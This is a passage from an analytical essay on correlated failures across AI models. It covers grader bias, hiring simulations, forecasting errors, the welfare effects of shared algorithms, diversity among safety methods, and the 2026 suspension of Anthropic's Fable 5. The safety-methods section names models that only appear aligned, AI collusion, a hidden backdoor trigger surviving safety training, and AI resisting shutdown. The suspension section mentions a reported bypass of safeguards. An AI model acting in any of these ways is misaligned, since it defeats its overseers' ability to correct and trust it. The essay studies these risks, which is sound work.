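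Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend. Suppose two models each make independent mistakes on 2% of questions, and the answer key is wrong on another 2%. Both models are actually wrong on only 0.04% of questions, but both are marked wrong on about 2%. They agree on nearly all of those because both gave the right answer. As models improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

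### Grading and hiring

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers when they have no answer key. If both models would give the same wrong answer, the grader marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overestimated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from the same company. They underestimated models more accurate than themselves because they marked some right answers wrong.

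In a study by Goel and colleagues, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family graded two other models. It marked as correct 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy.

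Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If every employer used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If 20 employers each chose a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. When the 20 employers used different models, about 20% still got none.

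The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem, because employers who judge applicants accurately will also turn down many of the same people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this exclusion may be acceptable. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar, but that they rarely all rejected the same person.

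### Hard questions and tempting answers

Two models can also fail together just because some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. If both models always answer half of the questions correctly, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right on each of the others, each is right on 80% of questions overall. But both are wrong on 8% of questions, instead of the 4% expected if all questions were equally hard.

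Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. If three quarters of all wrong answers go to one option and the rest are split evenly between the other two, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same answer 59% of the time, almost exactly the figure for HELM.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards to allow for this. Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and the one by Kim and colleagues. The team used item response theory, a method from the design of exams, which estimates the chance that a model handles an item correctly as

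P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, dᵢ is how easy item i is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the method can allow for tempting wrong answers. Any correlation between two models that these factors don't explain is possible evidence of monoculture. With this method, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

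Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not an important factor, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. Jo and colleagues tested this more directly by estimating the difficulty of every item and then checking what correlation remained after accounting for it.

But their method can hide real similarity, because it measures a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong. If every model had learned the same false claim from the web, questions about it would simply look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The models seemed almost unrelated, and their similarity emerged only as the team added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

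They concluded that there is some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models cluster by developer. The HELM results are inconclusive, because the models may be too similar for a comparison to show what they have in common.

Someone choosing a backup model mainly needs to know how often both models fail on the same question. If both fail on the same 10% of questions, the backup doesn't help with those, whatever the reason. The reason matters more when deciding what to try next, because a different kind of model might correct a shared flaw but might do no better on questions that are hard for everyone.

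Researchers have had a similar dispute about creative writing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that different models' answers to open-ended requests were 71% to 82% similar on average, and suggested shared data or training on AI-written text as possible causes. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the study compared these answers only with answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request tend to look similar even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so this stricter comparison still showed some sameness. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared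 it to a river.

### Forecasts by models and people

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chance of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each forecast's error is the estimate minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro concluded that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

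This overstates how similar the models are, because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Even two forecasters who chose probabilities at random, independently of each other, would have correlated errors. If their probabilities averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the events happened, the correlation would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not by itself evidence of monoculture. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that they make the same mistakes.

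People seem to have had much the same bias before chatbots could have influenced them. On questions that Metaculus resolved before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, people's errors varied across five topics in nearly the same way as the models' errors. On technology questions, people and models both overestimated the chance of a yes by about 25 percentage points. The models may have learned this bias from human writing, though five topics are too few to be sure.

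Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that people had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models, with an uncertainty range of −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it is weak evidence either way. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy these models, since their average squared error was about half that of the best model.

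### Results from newer models

Chen also tested a larger pool of 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counted the questions that every model got wrong. Any system that picks one of the models' answers will get those questions wrong.

| Test | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Science, multiple choice | 130 | 0% |
| Mathematics | 330 | 5.2% |
| Programming (18 models) | 63 | 7.9% |
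| Science, written answers | 79 | 12.7% |

The 79 questions in the last row had also appeared in multiple-choice form, where at least one model got each of them right. Luck may explain much of the difference. If 50 models guessed independently among four options, the chance of all of them being wrong would be less than one in a million. A multiple-choice test of many models can therefore fail to reveal questions that none of them can answer without guessing.

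These percentages come from only 17 questions in mathematics and five in programming. The best model scored 84% on the mathematics test, which seems low for 2026, so some of the joint failures may be grading errors.

As with Stirling's measure D, comparing models only in pairs cannot show how often the whole group will fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the mistakes of any two are independent. If all three are fully independent, they all fail together 12.5% of the time. If the third is wrong whenever the first two are both right or both wrong, and right otherwise, they all fail together 25% of the time. If the third is wrong whenever just one of the first two is wrong, and right otherwise, they never all fail together. The correlation between every pair is zero in all three cases. On the mathematics test, Chen's most detailed statistical model of the pairwise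 correlations predicted that all the AI models would fail on 2.3% of questions, less than half the actual rate.

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher rate of joint failure in medicine. They gave nine leading models 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment, and on 42% of the decisions, no model gave the correct answer. That figure probably exaggerates the problem. For 419 of the decisions, the "correct" answer was the treatment a doctor had given in a published case, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. On the other 1,586, which came from treatment guidelines, the joint failure rate was 36%. Software scored those answers partly by how many words they shared with the official answer, so it may have rejected some good ones.

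Shared mistakes also limit how much a group gains from averaging its estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, which fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 after the analysis limited the influence of extreme quantities and removed the general effect of size. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, and faults in the answer key explained little of the result.

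Copies of one model are a poor substitute for different models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and attributes this to tuning models on people's preferences. That explanation fits Goel and colleagues' finding that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

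Better models are not always more alike. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested the common sense of 12 models. The most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker models, and each of the five least similar pairs included Claude Opus 4.7. But the similarity measure does not adjust for accuracy, so a model that rarely fails will tend to look different from the rest.

### Failures nobody has tested for

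Using several models hedges against ignorance only if they fail separately in situations that no benchmark covers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) came close to testing this by checking whether differences between models on one kind of task predict separate failures on another.

Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and measured how different the models were by compressing their answers in pairs. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, because the software can reuse patterns from one to shorten the other. The researchers adjusted for how often each character appears, so the measure mainly reflects the order of the characters.

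They then compared the models' mistakes on ten benchmarks. To allow for tempting wrong answers, they estimated how often the other 36 models chose each one and subtracted the agreement this would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess agreement averaged 0.17 for the most similar models and 0.09 for the least similar. Differences in the answers' meanings had almost no effect on the average.

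This is encouraging because it suggests that some differences between models carry over to new tasks. But the correlation was only −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning, so the measure accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs ranked. Even the least similar models shared more mistakes than chance would predict. The benchmarks were also ordinary tests with known answers, and an unforeseen failure may have little in common with them.

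Two models that make different mistakes in mathematics could still have learned the same false claim about a medicine, just as corn hybrids with different parents all had T cytoplasm. An attack designed for one model may also work on others.

A company can learn more by testing models on the work it wants them to do. If two models never fail together on 300 randomly chosen tasks, the company can be about 95% confident that they fail together on fewer than 1% of such tasks. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks without a joint failure. Either result applies only to the kinds of task in the sample, much as Hooker's tests of T cytoplasm applied only to the strains he used.

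## Does sharing an AI model do harm, and what would variety cost?

Organisations often choose the same AI model because it is the best available. The usual worry is that a hidden flaw would then affect all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing can lead to worse decisions even when nothing unexpected happens and the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

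### Two employers and one algorithm

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, using either its own private assessment or an algorithm available to both. The private assessments are independent, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

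Suppose there are three candidates, one star and two ordinary ones. The table shows how often each method puts the star in each place.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private assessment | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Shared algorithm | 64% | 23% | 13% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on one list, so the star gets a job 87% of the time. If both use private assessments, the firm that hires first picks the star 60% of the time. When it misses her, the second firm picks her 72.5% of the time. That is the 60% of the time it ranks her first, plus half of the 25% of the time it ranks her second, because half the time the first firm has already hired the person ranked above her. The star then gets a job 60% + 40% × 72.5%, or 89% of the time. The algorithm is better than either private assessment, but two firms that share it are more likely to miss the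 star because the second firm doesn't make its own assessment.

Neither firm has a reason to go back to its own assessment, as its chances of hiring the star show.

| | Rival uses private assessment | Rival uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses private assessment | 44.5% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses algorithm | 47.1% | 43.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with a 43.5% chance instead of 44.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. The harm disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In this example, both firms gain from sharing it if it puts the star last less than 11% of the time.

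Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the private assessments are, some slightly more accurate algorithm can produce this trap. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on each list must be better on average than the second. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors, but not in all. In one model sharing makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

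The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire was 0.551 when the firms shared an algorithm and 0.552 when they didn't. In another example the loss was about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

### A defence of shared algorithms

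Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the dangers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) first address the fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. They reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms choose. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten miss out whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. When firms share an algorithm, the runner-up at one is the top remaining candidate at the next.

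In Kim and colleagues' simulation, sharing a model left more people without interviews, but the simulation did not measure who got jobs. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an extra interview usually has little value unless it changes who gets hired. Sharing can change who misses out, and a single algorithm with an extreme bias could exclude a whole social group. But they find no general reason to expect such exclusion more often under one algorithm than under many. A shared system is also easier to audit, because investigators can trace every outcome to one ranking.

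They think the argument from information is sounder. In their simulations, firms with independent algorithms hired better people than firms sharing one algorithm of the same quality. But a shared system that averaged all the independent estimates did best, because each decision used all the firms' information. Averaging 25 independent estimates cuts the typical error to a fifth of a single estimate's.

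Variety also leads people to try more options. Suppose the better of two restaurants happens to serve its first few customers badly. If everyone relies on the same reviews, they may all stay away, but separate groups with their own reviews have several chances to discover how good it is. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, given enough time, separate groups are more likely to identify the better option. But in their hiring simulations, a combined system again did better overall than separate ones.

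They acknowledge that such a system may be impractical because somebody has to collect all the data and build every component. Their simulations also assume that the models' errors are independent. Real models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the advantage of using several models separately, but also reduces the gain from averaging them.

### When everyone can make the same mistake

This defence relies on the fact that two firms can't hire the same person, so even firms with identical rankings have to make different choices. Nothing similar limits a shared mistake in medicine. If a model recommends a dangerous dose, every hospital that uses it can give that dose on the same day. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

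They do extend their argument to lending, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money. This is a good reply to the worry that fewer people will get loans, but lenders could still lose money together. If every bank's model underestimates the same risk, the banks can all lend to people who will default at the same time. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite an account of the last financial crisis in which lenders had come to judge credit in similar ways, which then failed when the economy changed.

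A combined system can also fail as a whole. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different diagnostic model, and each model has an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw. On average, 0.5 hospitals will have a flawed model, and there is almost no chance that all ten will. If the hospitals instead share a system that takes a majority vote of the ten models, the sound models will nearly always outvote the flawed ones. But if the voting software itself has a 1% chance of a flaw, there is a 1% chance that all ten hospitals fail together.

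The average number of hospitals affected falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the combined system is better unless losing all ten at once is more than five times as bad as losing ten one at a time. It could be that bad, because patients would have no working hospital nearby. The hospitals could keep their separate models as a fallback, but they would have to pay for both systems.

Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the harm, since a firm that finds good candidates its rivals overlooked gains an advantage. Competition gives firms much less reason to guard against unforeseen failures. A firm that uses an unusual model for protection bears the cost every year but sees no benefit until the common model fails.

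They cite a result that, when firms can choose their methods freely, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. This limit cannot hold in every case, because Kleinberg and Raghavan found cases where a bad hire costs more than it brings in and sharing a model turns an overall gain into a loss. Unforeseen failures are likely to be of this kind.

### Training models that fail differently

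One remedy is to train several models that are all accurate but make different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a developer can do this with only one set of training data. They found that training again on the same data may avoid a mistake caused by the random choices made during training, but won't help if the cause is a gap in the data.

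Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand has an unusual background, and a model learns to recognise such people only if its training data includes one. A sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing none. Every model trained on that sample may then reject these people, however many models there are. Cutting the chance of missing them to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600 applicants, and cutting it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues proved that for some problems no training method can avoid this need for extra data. They warn that running several models gives "false security" without independent data.

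When the data are adequate, a developer can exploit the random choices. Cohen and colleagues used a training method that, for any fixed set of random choices, usually gives the same answer even if the data change. If a single model has a chance q of getting a case wrong, and changing the data changes its answer with a chance of at most ρ, then the chance that k models all get it wrong is at most

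(2q + √ρ)^k

This limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible training samples. With q at 10% and ρ at 1%, three models all fail together at most 2.7% of the time, on at least 90% of training samples. But halving ρ requires at least roughly four times as much data, so it usually takes less data to give each model its own training set.

A developer can also split its existing data in half and train a separate model on each half. If some rule available to the models fits the data perfectly, both models can be wrong at once less often than a single model trained on all the data would be wrong. Each model may be less accurate by itself, so splitting the data helps only if someone can use one model's right answer when the other is wrong.

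These results cover yes-or-no decisions, and Cohen and colleagues leave text-generating models to future work. The results are still discouraging for large language models, because a gap in the web text these models share could affect all of them, and there is no comparable body of text to fill it.

This also weakens the case for limiting market share. Hedden and Raghavan mention a proposal to ban any one company or its algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. Such a law would guarantee several suppliers, but their models could still make the same mistakes.

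### What variety costs

Some variety among AI models costs society nothing extra, because competing companies already train their own. Making the models more different is expensive, because training a model from scratch on separate data requires its own computing power. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper, but the new model can inherit the old one's flaws.

Keeping weaker models in use for the sake of variety also lowers accuracy. If the best model gets 95% of tasks right and the alternative gets 90%, an organisation that splits its work equally between them gets 92.5% right. The diversity premium is 2.5 percentage points for as long as the organisation keeps that split. Sending only a tenth of the work to the alternative reduces the premium to half a point and keeps staff familiar with it, but more of the organisation's work is then affected if the best model fails.

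Safety work has to cover more models too. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American and British governments, outside organisations and company staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards on one model, Fable 5. Suppose testers have 6,000 hours, each model has one serious flaw, and testers find flaws at a steady rate of one per 2,000 hours. The table compares spending all the hours on one model with dividing them among three.

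| | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing hours per model | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a given model keeps its flaw | 5% | 37% |
| Chance that every model keeps its flaw | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one model keeps its flaw | 5% | 75% |

Here variety does nothing to prevent a total failure and makes partial failures much more common. But if testers would never think to look for the flaw, extra hours on a single model achieve nothing, while three models with different flaws still give some protection. Variety is therefore most useful against the flaws that testing is least likely to find. It also requires less extra testing if testers can apply what they learn from one model to the others.

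### Diversity among AI safety methods

Developers can also combine several methods of making one model safe, so that one catches what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail only one time in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than a single method that fails 1% of the time.

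Dung and Mai examined seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them. One condition is that developers won't pay the method's "safety tax", meaning its extra cost or loss of performance. The others are:

- very large or sudden gains in AI ability
- models that only appear to share their developers' aims, from early in training
- collusion between AI systems
- training on a narrow task that causes bad behaviour elsewhere
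- tasks that are as hard to check as to do
- good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations

The last column of the table counts how many of these six conditions could defeat each method, based on Dung and Mai's discussion.

| Method | How it works | Safety tax | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | Low | 5 |
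| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | Low | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Low | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter internal patterns linked to traits such as dishonesty | Low to moderate | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one | High | 3 |
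| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | High | 1, with 1 unclear |

The three cheapest training methods share almost all their weaknesses, because they depend on similar training and on someone being able to judge the results. In 2024 researchers showed that three standard methods, even when used together, could fail to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. Debate and representation engineering look more complementary, since only poor generalisation from training could defeat both. But when Dung and Mai wrote, nobody had shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

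Dung and Mai call their judgments exploratory. The comparison may also favour new ideas, because people have had less time to discover how they fail. Scientist AI, for example, was still a proposal, so its low count may partly reflect a lack of experience with it.

The analysis is still a good argument for funding dissimilar research. Suppose the leading method has a 70% chance of working. A similar method has a 60% chance, but would work in only a tenth of the cases where the leading one fails. Developing both raises the chance that at least one works to 73%. Replacing the similar method with a very different one that has only a 20% chance, independent of the first, would raise it to 76%. Spending the same money on the leading method alone would be better only if that raised its chance above 76%.

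A company might not fund the less promising method even when this calculation favours it. Dung and Mai expect private developers to avoid methods with a high safety tax for fear of falling behind, and think publicly funded projects could pursue them more easily. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method designed to prevent that. The reserve helps only if developers notice that the current method has failed, and they may not notice if a model merely appears safe.

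### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Users have their own reasons to prepare to switch models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately.

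The government was concerned about cybersecurity, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the method revealed only minor weaknesses, which other companies' models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reports that the models came back with new safeguards and changes to access, so customers who had waited did not get exactly the same service.

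The episode showed how suddenly access can end, but it was a weak test of how easily users can switch. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Fable had been widely released only that week and that Anthropic tightly limited access to Mythos. Few customers could have come to depend on either, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Leaving a model after several years would probably be much harder, because staff would have built instructions, software and working habits around it.

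A tested backup may be worth its cost. Suppose losing access to its AI model costs a company $100,000 a day, and adapting to another model takes ten days without preparation and one day with it. Preparation saves $900,000 in each long outage. If the preparation costs $50,000 a year, it pays for itself when the chance of such an outage is above about 6% a year.

The backup also must not fail for the same reason as the main model. An older Anthropic model was enough in June, but would not have been if the order had covered the whole company. A model from another American company would protect against a company-wide order, but not against a wider American export ban.

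李 (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* that some businesses therefore became more interested in models they could download to their own servers, where no supplier could switch them off. Many of the most popular of these models were Chinese. In India, the suspension prompted proposals for a $5 billion annual fund to build the country's own AI and calls to use open models, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

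### Models that nobody can recall

A downloadable model protects users from losing access because its developer cannot take it back. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. Once other people have copies, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. If researchers later find that the model is dangerous, it will be as hard to recall as CFCs already in the air.

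By contrast, a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. This makes the release reversible for the developer and the government but less dependable for users. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours, which would have been valuable if the danger had been serious, but customers had no say in the decision.

Developers could reduce this conflict by offering a model on their own servers for a year before publishing its weights. They could withdraw it if serious faults appeared during that year, and users would eventually get a copy that nobody could switch off. Users would depend on the developer until then, and some faults might take longer than a year to appear.
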